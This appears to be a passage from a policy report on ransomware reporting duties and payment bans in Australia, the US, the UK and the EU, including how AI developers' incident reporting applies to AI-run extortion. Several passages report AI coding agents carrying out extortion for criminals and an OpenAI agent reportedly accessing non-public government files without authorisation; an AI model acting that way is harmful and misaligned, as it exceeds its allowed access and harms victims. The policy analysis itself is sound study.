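| Who reports | Businesses with turnover of A$3 million or more; operators of critical infrastructure | Covered organisations in critical infrastructure | Medium and large organisations |
| Trigger | A payment | A qualifying incident; a payment | A ransomware attack |
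| Deadline | 72 hours after paying | 72 hours for an incident; 24 hours for a payment | 72 hours after discovery; again after 28 days |
| Penalty | Up to A$19,800 | No fine for a late report; subpoena and court action | None announced |

Under Australia's Cyber Security Act 2024, a business must report a ransom payment even if somebody else makes it on its behalf, and gifts and services count as payments, according to the Department of Home Affairs' *Mandatory ransomware and cyber extortion payment reporting is active*. The report covers the dates of the attack and its discovery, the effect on the business and its customers, the malware used, the weaknesses the attackers exploited, the demand, the payment and a short account of the negotiations. The department's list does not include the state of the victim's backups, whether the decryption key worked, any promise to delete data, or later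 demands.

In one example from the Department of Home Affairs, a company pays after an attack on its software supplier, and the criminals publish the stolen data anyway. The company must report within 72 hours. If the criminals published on the fourth day, the company would already have reported, and the department describes no duty to update the report. A victim that receives a demand and doesn't pay has no duty to report.

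The first figures became public through a freedom of information request by Secolve, a Sydney security firm. iTnews' *Australia's big end of town is paying ransomware groups* (2026) combined them with newer numbers from the department. In the first eight months, to January 2026, at least 75 businesses above the turnover threshold reported paying, between seven and 13 each month. Operators of critical infrastructure made another 19 reports, for a total of 94 payments. The department expects reports to increase as businesses get used to the duty, so a rise in the next few years won't necessarily mean more victims are paying.

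Those 94 payments could already help settle the disputed question of how often payers face a further demand. If each came from a different organisation, about seven payers would have faced one at the Dutch rate of 7.6%, and about 35 at Proofpoint's rate of 37%. That difference is much too large to be chance, so asking each payer one follow-up question would show which rate is closer to the truth in Australia. An ASD spokesperson warned iTnews that payers may be "targeted by another attack", and the government could check this with the payers on its list.

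Reinfection is harder to measure, because detecting a doubled risk would take about 220 victims who paid and as many similar victims who refused. At nearly 12 payments a month, Australia should have 220 payers by about the end of 2026, but it will have no refusers to compare them with.

In the United States, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require reports of both attacks and payments once CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA published a proposal in April 2024 and missed its legal deadline of October 2025. It held more public meetings in June 2026, and Covington's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026) suggested that the rule might appear in September. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the rule went to the White House for review on 1 October and was still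 there on 10 November. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA.

The act sets no fine for a late report. CISA can ask a company for information, then issue a subpoena, then refer the matter to the Justice Department, which can take the company to court. The government has not released the final text, so it is still uncertain what the report will contain. On 9 November CISA introduced a more detailed form for incident reports in general, with questions about malware, social engineering, hacking techniques and insider threats. Mascellino notes that the agency did not say whether it would use the form under CIRCIA.

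The British plan covers attacks as well as payments, so its data would include victims who refused to pay. The Cabinet Office claims it will ensure that "all cases of ransomware are logged", but smaller organisations need not report. The government says it will encourage them to report voluntarily, as more than 300 businesses did in the past year.

The second British report, due after 28 days, should come late enough to show whether a decryption key worked. In the Change Healthcare and PowerSchool cases, though, it would have missed the new demands, which arrived more than a month after the theft.

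### How much goes unreported

Meurs and colleagues relied on an estimate that about 40% of Dutch ransomware attacks reach the police. In Australia, the ASD still believes "most cybercrime goes unreported", and the Department of Home Affairs' *Ransomware and Cyber Extortion Incident Reporting* describes many extortion attacks as unreported. British ministers admit they lack a full picture. Neither government gives a national figure as specific as the Dutch one.

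Missing cases matter more if payers are less likely to report than refusers, and payers have more to hide, especially if the money went to a group under sanctions. Suppose criminals attack 1,000 organisations, of which 400 pay and 600 refuse, and that 25% of the payers and 50% of the refusers go to the police. The police would receive 400 reports, 100 of them from payers. Their records would cover 40% of the attacks and show a payment rate of 25%, as in the Dutch records, but the true payment rate would be 40%. The Dutch data don't rule this out.

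A legal duty will probably raise the share of victims who report, but some still won't. The maximum Australian fine is less than 5% of Coveware's latest median ransom, so a company paying to keep an attack secret could treat it as a small extra cost. Better reporting will also make crime appear to rise at first. The ASD counted 20% more attacks in the year to June 2026 and thinks the rise probably reflects greater awareness and more reporting. If the UK starts mandatory reporting and its payment ban at the same time, it will have no reliable earlier count to judge the ban against.

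Reporting thresholds would exempt small businesses in both Australia and the UK, and AI may widen this gap. If agents make attacks cheap enough to be worth carrying out for a $10,000 ransom, more of the victims will be small businesses. A government could survey a random sample of them, as it does to measure burglary, instead of making every small business learn the reporting rules.

### AI incidents and the developer's report

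An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system causes or nearly causes harm. Laws that require reports of AI incidents define them more narrowly and require the system's developer to report them. The victim of an AI-run extortion may have to report it under cyber security law, while the developer may have to report the same attack to a different office.

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants, to report serious incidents to national authorities. OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents* lists the harms that count as serious incidents under the draft guidance: death, serious damage to health, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious damage to property or the environment.

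The European Commission stated in a 2025 consultation notice, *AI Act*, that this duty would apply from August 2026. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Article 73 concerns the same systems, so it will probably have little effect before those dates.

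The coding agents criminals have used are not normally high-risk systems. A separate part of the Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The amendment gives the office sole supervision of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A hospital shutdown caused by an agent would probably count as a serious incident. The theft of a company's customer files is harder to classify, although a large loss of personal data might count as a violation of fundamental rights.

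California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Criminal misuse of a model generally counts only if the harm comes from what the law calls a catastrophic risk, meaning a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Extortion is among the conduct that can qualify, but only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight.

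The criminal who used Claude Code against 17 organisations in 2025 directed the work and reviewed the results. Even if each victim had spent $1.7 million on recovery, the mean in the Sophos survey, the total would have been about $29 million. At that cost per victim, a campaign would need almost 600 victims to reach $1 billion, and California might not treat them as one incident. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to apply from 1 January 2027, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours, but it also concerns very large harms and would probably miss the same cases.

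The 2025 campaign is a useful test because it had many victims and a developer knew about it. Anthropic did not say where the victims were, so the table shows what each set of rules would have required if it had applied to them.

| Rules | Who would report | Would they report the campaign? |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Victims above the threshold that paid | Only the payments |
| US CIRCIA rule | Covered victims | Probably the healthcare providers and emergency services |
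| UK plan | Medium and large victims | Unclear, because the criminal encrypted nothing |
| EU AI Act | The developer | Unclear, because it depends on whether the thefts were serious incidents |
| California and New York | The developer | Probably not |

The British uncertainty comes from the word "ransomware". The Cabinet Office describes it as malicious software that encrypts or steals data, but a criminal whose agent logs in with stolen passwords may not need malicious software. The law could avoid the problem by covering every demand for money over stolen data or locked systems, as Australia's rules do with the phrase "cyber extortion".

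Even if victims and AI developers both had to report, their reports might never be linked. If all 17 victims had been Australian businesses above the reporting threshold, then at Coveware's recent payment rate of 15% for data-only extortion, two or three would have paid and reported it. Those reports would have given the government no sign that the same criminal had attacked 14 or 15 other organisations, or that an AI agent had done most of the work. Anthropic knew about the agent and the other targets but did not report whether anyone had paid.

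### What a developer can see

A developer's records can show the instructions a criminal gave an AI agent, the organisations the agent attacked, the data it sorted and the demands it drafted. They are less likely to show what the victims did next.

Anthropic's analysis of 832 banned accounts shows the kind of material a developer can draw on, but the number of accounts doesn't directly give the number of crimes. One criminal may attack many organisations, and an account that looks like an attacker's may belong to a company whose key the attacker stole. A criminal who runs a freely downloadable model on his own machine leaves no records with its developer, so only the victim's report can reveal the attack.

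To connect the two kinds of report, officials need details that appear in both. The simplest are the victim's name and the date. The text of the ransom note or the payment address can also link victims who have never heard of each other. No single detail is reliable on its own. If an AI model copies a payment address from its training data, as JadePuffer's agent may have done, the same address could appear in unrelated criminals' notes, and matching on the address alone would make several attackers look like one.

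Developers could report more than the law requires, using a shorter form that lists the targets, dates, payment addresses and tasks the agent performed. A threshold far below $1 billion would suit extortion better. For example, a developer could report whenever it has good evidence that a criminal used its model to steal data and demand money for it. Such reports could also lead to warnings for victims who don't yet know about the theft.

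An attack by an AI agent need not involve a ransom. In September 2026, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to non-public files on a government health statistics site in June, though security researchers have questioned that account. A reporting duty triggered by a ransom payment would not cover incidents in which nobody pays.

### The fields

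The questions below would let officials count re-extortion and reinfection separately, learn what happened to stolen data, and compare the total costs of victims that paid and those that refused. Every victim above the threshold would answer them, including those that never considered paying.

| When | What to report | What it would help to show |
|---|---|---|
| 72 hours | How the attackers probably got in, and whether they locked files, copied them or both | Who else needs a warning |
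| 72 hours | The ransom note, payment address and name the attackers used | Which attacks belong together, and which match a developer's records |
| 72 hours | Whether backups could restore all, some or none of the locked systems | Whether payers and refusers were alike before the payment |
| 28 days | Whether anyone paid, how much, when, and for a key, deletion or both | The payment rate for each kind of extortion |
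| 28 days | Whether the key worked, and how much the victim restored with it | What a key is worth |
| 28 days | Attacks and payments in the previous two years | Whether payers already faced a higher risk |
| 28 days | Whether the victim closed the way in and rebuilt its systems | Whether a later break-in came through an old weakness |
| 28 days | Whether the victim had insurance or hired a response firm | Other differences between payers and refusers |
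| 28 days | Evidence that the attacker used AI | How common AI-run extortion is |
| 12 and 24 months | Any new demand over the first attack, from whom and for how much | Re-extortion |
| 12 and 24 months | Whether stolen data has appeared, where and when | Broken deletion promises |
| 12 and 24 months | Any new break-in, and how the attackers got in | Reinfection |
| 12 and 24 months | Ransom, restoration, lost business, legal costs and harm from publication, each listed separately | Whether payers spend more |

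Officials should ask victims about their backups within 72 hours, before most have decided whether to pay. A manager who has already spent $400,000 on a decryption key has a reason to remember the backups as unusable. Victims may not know the answer that early, so they could correct it at 28 days, and officials would keep both answers.

The later questions should avoid the phrase "another attack", which made the survey figures hard to interpret. Officials could ask separately whether anyone has demanded money over the same data or systems and whether anyone has broken in again. A new demand should count even if it comes under an unfamiliar name.

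Mandatory reporting should collect evidence of whether the attacker used AI, because most victims can only guess. A response firm could send the recovered scripts and command timestamps, the kind of evidence investigators used in the JadePuffer case. The victim could also check its own AI accounts for unexplained use, which might reveal a stolen key. Without such evidence, "unknown" is a more useful answer than a guess.

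Even this list would miss some broken promises, such as a quiet sale of a payer's data. Police who seize a gang's server could find some of these by checking it for data from organisations that reported paying for deletion.

### Burden, secrecy and punishment

Victims have to answer the first questions while their systems are still down. An American utility may also have to report one incident to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition, according to Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization*. The law firm Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* lists duplicate reports among the main complaints about CISA's proposal, along with the number of companies covered and the records they would have to keep. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross answered that "a lot of attention" had gone into making the final rule fit existing requirements,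 according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

Only three of the 13 questions above need an answer within 72 hours. If 1,000 organisations each spent two hours on the 12-month follow-up form and two on the 24-month form, at £50 an hour, the total cost would be £200,000, less than the Sophos median for a single recovery. Governments could reduce this cost by following up every payer but only an equal number of refusers. They would have to chase organisations that don't reply, because a company that has paid twice may be the least willing to respond.

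Keeping the reports secret is a more serious problem. Criminals mostly can't see who has paid, but a government that collects these reports would hold a list of who paid and how much. The Cabinet Office announced its plan days after the Department for Work and Pensions disclosed a cyber incident. Officials could store the names in a separate system from the answers and delete the link after the last follow-up. They should not collect insurance limits, because criminals paid Angelo Martino for that kind of information and researchers need to know only whether the victim had cover.

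Fear of punishment could deter businesses from reporting payments even if the form is short and the data secure. Under the Australian law, courts and tribunals generally can't use a payment report as evidence against the business that made it. The exceptions include prosecutions for false information, penalties under the Cyber Security Act itself, and inquiries by royal commissions or coroners. Home Affairs can pass reports to the National Cyber Security Coordinator and on to an intelligence agency. Neither may use them to pursue the victim for breaking other laws, and the ASD stresses that it is not a regulator.

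The UK has not announced comparable protection, and victims there have some reason to worry about sanctions. Martin reports that British authorities opened their first investigation into a suspected breach of cyber sanctions in 2026. Full immunity for anyone who reports would go too far, because a company could then pay a sanctioned group and avoid penalties by reporting the payment. A reasonable compromise would bar the use of the report as evidence but let investigators gather their own. A victim that knowingly paid a sanctioned group may still not report it, so the published payment rate should come with a warning that it probably omits such payments.

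## Whether to ban payments

Reporting rules leave victims free to pay, while a payment ban removes that choice for the victims it covers.

### What each kind of ban forbids

| Kind of ban | Who may not pay | What stays legal | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctioned recipients only | Everyone | Paying any group that is not under sanctions | UK and US, in force |
| Public bodies | State agencies and local governments, sometimes schools | Payments by companies | North Carolina and Florida, in force |
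| Public bodies and critical infrastructure | Also operators of services such as power and transport | Payments by other companies and individuals | UK plan of December 2026 |
| Everyone | All organisations and individuals | Nothing | An option the UK assessed in 2025 |

Sanctions rules depend on who receives the money. In the United States, they were the main legal obstacle to paying until states began to pass their own bans, according to the law firm McDermott Will & Emery. Britain has sanctioned 63 Russian-speaking ransomware criminals since 2024, the Cabinet Office reports. Victims often can't tell whether one of them is behind a demand, because the same people run several brands and a sanctioned group can change its name. A ban on payments by particular organizations, such as hospitals, is harder to evade this way because it depends on who pays.

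The Home Office's *Ransomware consultation options assessment* (2025) sets out the widest version of a ban. It would have stopped individuals in the UK, British businesses and foreign businesses operating there from paying attackers for a decryption key, for silence or for any other reason.

### The British plan

The British government's plan of 3 December would ban ransom payments by the whole public sector, including hospitals, schools and councils, and by operators of critical infrastructure such as power stations and transport hubs. Central government departments are already barred from paying, the law firm Slaughter and May notes. Communications is one of Britain's 13 critical sectors, but the government has yet to decide which internet providers, cloud platforms and data centres the ban covers, according to CircleID's *UK Proposes Ransomware Payment Ban for Public Services and Critical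 Infrastructure*. *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* (Zorz, 2026) cites a BBC report that the ban will extend to data-only extortion and that organisations that break it will face penalties, including fines.

Companies outside the ban may still pay, but they must report the payment to the government within 24 hours, according to Business Quarter's *Britain advances restrictions on ransomware payments* (2026).

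The ban will go into the National Security Bill, which the government announced in the King's Speech and Parliament has yet to pass. *UK Plans Ransomware Payment Ban for Public-Sector Bodies, Critical National Infrastructure* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the exact penalties, any exemptions and the start date are still undecided. The National Cyber Action Plan, which the prime minister's office has scheduled for 9 December, may settle some of these details.

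The 2025 assessment also gives the main reason for not banning everyone from paying. The Home Office had found little support in industry for a complete ban, and broad agreement that paying is sometimes a victim's best option and should remain possible as a last resort. That reasoning applies to a hospital at least as well as to a furniture maker. The government presumably wants to ban hospitals from paying because they are the targets it most wants criminals to leave alone, but this assumes that a ban can deter attacks on them.

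The public consultation drew 273 responses. The Home Office's *Government response to ransomware legislative proposals* (2025) reports that 72% of those who answered the survey supported the targeted ban and 23% opposed it. A quarter wanted to ban all payments, and another quarter wanted a smaller extension of the targeted ban. People chose whether to respond, so these figures reflect the views of interested parties rather than the whole country.

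### North Carolina and Florida

Two American states have had bans on ransom payments for several years. North Carolina passed the first in its state budget, after the fuel company Colonial Pipeline paid a $4.4 million ransom in 2021. The state's House had approved the ban unanimously, the trade magazine Government Technology reports. It applies to all three branches of state government, the University of North Carolina, cities, counties, schools and community colleges, according to JD Supra's *Not in My Backyard*.

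Public bodies in North Carolina may not even communicate with the attackers and must instead consult the state's Department of Information Technology. The statute, quoted in *Why The North Carolina Ransomware Law Won't Help*, covers attackers who encrypt data and then offer to decrypt it for a ransom. CPO Magazine points out that it may therefore not cover attackers who steal data and threaten to release it without encrypting anything.

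Florida's ban took effect on 1 July 2022 and covers state agencies, counties and municipalities, which must also report an attack within 12 hours, according to Hunton's *Florida Enacts Law Prohibiting State Agencies from Paying Cyber Ransoms*. The ban does not cover schools. StateScoop, a news site about state government technology, quotes a defender of that choice who cites the services schools provide and the data they hold on families. The same article reports that the Ransomware Task Force, an expert group with White House backing, wanted to discourage payments but could not agree on whether to ban them.

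Pew Charitable Trusts' *States Weigh Bans on Ransomware Payoffs* (2021) reports that a Texas bill to ban payments died in committee while New York and Pennsylvania were considering theirs. Hunton's *North Carolina Becomes First State to Prohibit Public Entities from Paying Ransoms* reports that Pennsylvania's Senate later approved a ban on using taxpayers' money for ransoms unless the governor authorised it, and that New York considered a ban that would also have covered private companies.

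Neither North Carolina nor Florida appears to have published a comparison of attacks, or of recovery times, before and after its ban. Ransomware hit North Carolina A&T University in April 2022, when the state's ban was already law, and shut down some of its online teaching. One attack can't show that the ban failed, since nobody knows how many others it prevented. In The Record's *An inside look into states' efforts to ban gov't ransomware payments*, Rob Main, North Carolina's chief risk officer, says the law removes the decision about whether to pay. That helps officials in the first hours of an attack, whether or not the ban deters criminals.

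Measuring whether a ban deters attacks in one state would take a long time. Suppose criminals attack 20 public bodies a year and a ban cuts that to 15. Yearly counts vary so much by chance that researchers would need about 11 years of data on each side of the ban to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall. They could get an answer sooner by comparing attacks on schools in Florida, which may pay ransoms, with attacks on schools in North Carolina, which may not, and checking the result against local governments in both states.

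Without such a study, the case for a ban depends on reasoning. It holds only if criminals know which victims are barred from paying, they choose other targets as a result, victims obey the ban, and essential services can survive without a decryption key.

### Who cannot pay

Criminals can see that a council or a hospital is a public body, but it is harder for them to tell whether the ban covers a power company or a data centre. Martin cites a BBC report that the government will notify the operators it considers critical but keep the full list secret on security grounds. The government's spokesperson did not answer when asked how the ban could deter criminals who don't know which victims it covers.

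The operator could tell the attackers that it is banned from paying, and perhaps show them the government's letter. By then they have already broken in and may have locked its systems, so the ban would shorten the negotiation without preventing the outage. Companies outside the ban could also claim to be under it. Attackers who have copied a company's files could search them for the letter, but failing to find it would prove little.

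The case for secrecy is stronger when attackers don't want money, because a published list would help a hostile state or a saboteur find the operators whose failure would do the most damage. The government could instead publish clear categories without names, such as every licensed electricity distributor. Extortionists would then learn most of what they need to know, while saboteurs would learn little they couldn't already find out.

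### Choosing other targets

Most criminals collect access in bulk, so they may not consider whether a victim can pay until they are inside. This was the main doubt about the ban at a workshop that the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, held in early 2025. Zorz reports that some of the 38 participants, who included security chiefs, insurers, lawyers and officials, thought the ban was unlikely to reduce attacks much because most attackers are opportunists who don't single out the UK.

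The Home Office thinks criminals are unlikely to shift their attacks to the rest of the economy, because ransomware attacks are opportunistic. But if criminals don't choose victims by their ability to pay, the ban won't protect hospitals either. If they do, the ban may protect hospitals partly by moving attacks elsewhere. The government therefore can't assume both that the ban will deter attacks on hospitals and that attacks won't shift to other victims.

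Criminals choose which networks to attack after gaining access to many, so a ban on ransom payments by public bodies could protect those bodies without reducing the total number of attacks. Suppose a criminal has access to 100 British networks, 30 of them in public bodies, and has time to attack 20. If he picks at random, he attacks about six public bodies and 14 companies. If he knows that public bodies won't pay, he attacks 20 companies, which is 43% more. Verona Johnstone-Hulse of the security company NCC Group expects a successful ban to shift attacks towards manufacturers and smaller firms in this way, according to the news site TechInformed.

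A shift like this could still be worthwhile, since an attack on a furniture maker endangers fewer people than one on a hospital. But the government would then have to defend the ban as a way of protecting the most important victims while leaving others somewhat worse off, rather than as a way of reducing ransomware.

The ban would only slightly reduce criminals' total income. The RUSI participants thought that UK victims probably make up a single-digit percentage of the world's total. Suppose the figure is 5%, a fifth of those victims fall under the ban, and 20% of victims everywhere pay. If every victim under the ban stopped paying, the worldwide payment rate would fall from 20% to 19.8%. The ban would therefore deter attacks only if criminals treated British public bodies as a separate group, or if many other countries passed bans too.

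### Payments in secret

"The temptation may be to pay and simply not report it," Kev Breen of the security company Immersive told TechInformed. Mark Jones, a partner at the law firm Payne Hicks Beach, cited a survey in which 43% of Italian companies admitted paying, although he said Italian law forbids it. The figure is second-hand, and it is unclear which law he meant. Sophos found a similar rate, 48%, among victims with encrypted files in many countries, so if the Italian companies were under a ban, it seems to have made little difference.

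Public bodies would find it harder to hide a payment, because auditors examine their spending and many officials would have to know. The Home Office also expects most reputable cryptocurrency brokers to refuse payments from organisations under the ban. A determined victim could find a less reputable broker, but a school's finance officer probably lacks the contacts and doesn't want to risk prosecution.

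Suppliers are a bigger gap. Schools and hospitals depend on outside IT firms, and Adam Blake of the security company ThreatSpike warned TechInformed that the ban won't be fully effective if it leaves those firms out. If criminals attack an IT firm and lock the files of 40 schools, the firm could pay even though the schools are banned from paying. In the consultation, 62% of respondents wanted to include suppliers and 27% did not. The Home Office was still working out its approach in 2025. Respondents also asked about companies whose foreign parent company might pay from outside the UK.

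Assuming each attempt costs $20,000, attackers break even when 5% of victims pay. To make attacks unprofitable, the ban therefore has to stop more than 95% of the victims it covers from paying, including secretly or through suppliers.

Secret payments also give criminals a new way to extort the victim again. If a hospital manager breaks the law to buy a decryption key, the criminals can threaten to reveal the payment, which gives the manager a stronger reason to pay again than the victim of a legal ransom would have. This is an inference, but the threat would be an obvious second demand for criminals with no reputation to protect.

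Heavier penalties would deter more payments but make victims who still pay more secretive. In the consultation, 44% of respondents thought civil penalties appropriate and 31% thought criminal penalties appropriate. Several warned that punishing victims would discourage them from reporting attacks, and the government would lose the figures it needs to judge whether the ban works. Penalizing the people who approve a payment, but no one for reporting an attack, would limit that loss.

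### Services without a key

In 2024, criminals attacked Synnovis, a pathology provider run as a joint venture between the National Health Service (NHS) and a private company. By 26 September, two London hospital trusts had postponed 10,152 acute outpatient appointments and 1,710 elective procedures, according to the Home Office. Some respondents to the consultation wanted exceptions for cases like this, where an outage threatens lives.

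The ban would cause only the part of such harm that a ransom would have prevented. Suppose paying would have shortened the disruption by a quarter, preventing about 3,000 of the 11,862 postponements. If every hospital would otherwise have paid, a ban would need to prevent a quarter of attacks to leave patients no worse off overall. If only one hospital in five would have paid, which is about the current rate among Coveware's clients, the ban would need to prevent only one attack in 20.

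The best argument for the British plan is that a ban would need to prevent only one attack in 20 to be worthwhile. That threshold is low because most victims already refuse to pay, but for the same reason a ban would take little money from the criminals. Nobody has shown that a ban would prevent even that many attacks. The threshold is also an average, and the harm from a ban would fall mainly on a few people, such as the patients of a hospital whose backups the attackers destroyed.

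Refusing to pay does less damage when an organisation has prepared for it. The British Library did not pay or engage with the criminals who attacked it in October 2023, and its research services were severely restricted for two months. Redcar and Cleveland council put its losses from a 2020 attack at about £8.7 million, and 135,000 people lost access to its online services. Better backups would probably have helped both organisations more than permission to pay.

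The government's announced funding doesn't match this need very well. The Cabinet Office presents £90 million as support for the ban, but it is for small and medium-sized businesses, most of which will remain free to pay. Hospitals and councils may gain from a separate £154 million in the Budget, of which £60 million will fund a national "Cyber Shield". In 2025, Ellie Ludlam of the law firm Pinsent Masons asked how victims would recover if they could neither pay nor restore their systems by technical means. The government did not answer this in its December announcement.

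North Carolina also forbids public bodies to talk to the attackers, a restriction that a payment ban doesn't need and that can hurt victims. The law firm Connell Foley argues that even a victim that will never pay can use the conversation to learn what the attackers took and to gain time to secure its network. One of the Dutch victims refused to pay after seeing a list of its stolen files, but a public body in North Carolina may not ask the attackers for such a list.

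### What victims lose under a ban

The evidence on repeat attacks only weakly supports the argument that paying is usually a mistake, and that a ban would therefore do victims little harm and save some of them from a bad decision. Nobody has shown that paying causes reinfection, and a victim can allow for the risk of re-extortion by offering less.

The government relies more on cost. The Home Office cites 2023 industry research in which victims who paid had average costs of $5.06 million, excluding the ransom, against $5.17 million for those who didn't. The department concludes that payers probably spent more overall. This is likely to be right, since few companies facing losses that large would pay a ransom smaller than the $110,000 difference. But the comparison doesn't show that payers would have saved money by refusing. They more often lack usable backups, so refusing would probably have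 cost them more than it cost the companies that did refuse.

The evidence on deletion supports a ban much more strongly. Banning payments for deletion takes away something of doubtful value, while banning payments for a decryption key can take away a victim's fastest way to reopen. The Home Office draws the same distinction and reports a consensus in industry that the government should reduce payments made to keep stolen data from being published.

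North Carolina's statute seems backwards. Read literally, it bars a county from buying a decryption key, which the county can test on a sample file, but allows it to buy a promise to delete stolen data if the criminals encrypted nothing.

When a victim has no backups and faces a reliable group, a ban can be justified only by the attacks it would prevent on later victims. The food distributor, for example, came out $122,000 ahead by paying $400,000, and would lose that advantage under a ban. The kidnapping research can't show how many attacks a ban would prevent.

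### Cheaper attacks and worse promises

AI-run extortion makes deterrence harder. If AI agents cut the cost of an attempt to $2,000, attackers break even when only one victim in 200 pays, so a ban would have to stop more than 99.5% of payments instead of 95%. Schools would still be worth attacking if IT suppliers quietly paid for just one school in 200.

AI agents also remove the time limits that force criminals to choose between targets. The criminal with access to 100 networks skipped the 30 public bodies because he had time to attack only 20 networks. If his agents can attack all 100, he has no reason to skip the public bodies unless almost none of them will pay. If he attacks all 100, the ban would neither protect hospitals nor push attacks onto companies.

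An agent could easily check whether a victim is allowed to pay by reading its files or looking up its legal status. A careful group might use this to avoid negotiating with victims who are banned from paying. But a criminal who picks victims by scanning for weak systems, as the one in Anthropic's 2025 case seems to have done, might learn about a ban only after the damage is done.

A ban on payments by organisations also doesn't stop criminals from writing directly to patients, pupils or donors to demand money. AI agents can write thousands of these letters with little effort, and the people who receive them would be free to pay under every ban now in force or planned, unless the criminals are under sanctions. Some respondents to the British consultation were uneasy about extending a ban to individuals, who have less help and knowledge than companies.

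On the other hand, a ban costs a victim less when the decryption key is less likely to work. The food distributor would pay $400,000 for a key that has a 9% chance of being useless. Once that chance passes about 29%, the most it should pay falls below $400,000, so it would refuse even without a ban, and the ban would cost it nothing. In the first JadePuffer attack, the agent had kept no key, so a ban would have saved the victim from paying for nothing.

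When decryption keys don't work, a ban on payments does less harm to victims, but this applies mostly to attacks by amateurs with careless agents. Established groups are likely to keep supplying keys that work, so their victims would lose as much under a ban as before. Careless operators may also improve quickly, so a government shouldn't count on bad keys to limit the harm of its ban. Cheaper attacks also weaken a ban's deterrent effect, and that is likely to last longer, because attacks won't become more expensive again.

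### Alternatives to a ban

Britain dropped a scheme under which the government would have reviewed ransom payments before victims made them. Victims could still have paid as a last resort. The Home Office modelled the scheme on the rules against financing terrorism and thought a review would push victims to try their backups first, but it also expected criminals to shorten their deadlines to fit the government's. It thought that having victims announce an intention to pay, without a review, would change little. Respondents to the consultation were almost evenly split on a scheme covering the whole economy, with 47% in favour and 44% against, but only 36% of organisations supported it.

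Exemptions can soften a ban, and 43% of respondents wanted some while 40% wanted none. An exemption for danger to life is the most humane, but it rewards criminals for endangering lives. Pennsylvania's bill left the decision to the governor, so an extortionist could not count on approval. How often victims pay matters more than how an exemption is worded. If each attempt costs the attacker $20,000, attacks on exempt services stay profitable unless exempt and secret payments together follow fewer than 5% of attacks. At $2,000 per attempt, the limit is 0.5%.

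A recovery fund could pay victims for what a ban costs them. The distributor would need $122,000 to be no worse off, which is less than a third of the ransom, and none of it would go to criminals. Compensating 100 such victims a year would cost $12.2 million. Some companies might then neglect their backups, so the fund should pay only those that had tested theirs before the attack. But money can't make up for a postponed operation. For hospitals, the government would do better to spend the money in advance, and to bring in the ban only as each group of organisations shows it can restore its systems. The Home Office suggested something close to this in 2025, when it considered starting with a limited number of infrastructure operators.

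Forbidding insurers to reimburse ransoms would probably make payments smaller without making them much rarer. In the Dutch records, insured victims paid larger ransoms but did not pay more often. If an insurer reimburses half of any ransom and nothing else, the most the distributor should agree to pay doubles from $522,000 to $1,044,000. Smaller payments would still make attacks less profitable. If the typical ransom fell from $400,000 to $200,000, criminals who spend $20,000 per attempt would need 10% of attempts to end in payment to break even, up from 5%. Insurers should remain free to cover lost revenue, because that helps victims hold out against paying.

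A ban could also depend on what the payment is for. Banning all victims from paying for silence or the deletion of stolen data would fit the evidence better than banning hospitals from buying decryption keys, because victims would lose little of proven value. The ban would be easiest to enforce in data-only extortion, where there is no key to buy and the payment can only be for deletion or silence. After double extortion, a victim could claim that it had paid only for the key.

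Criminals might respond to a ban by going back to encryption, as Coveware already expects some to do, and an attack that shuts down a hospital is worse than one that copies its files. A government could limit that risk by starting the ban with law firms, where criminals mostly steal data.
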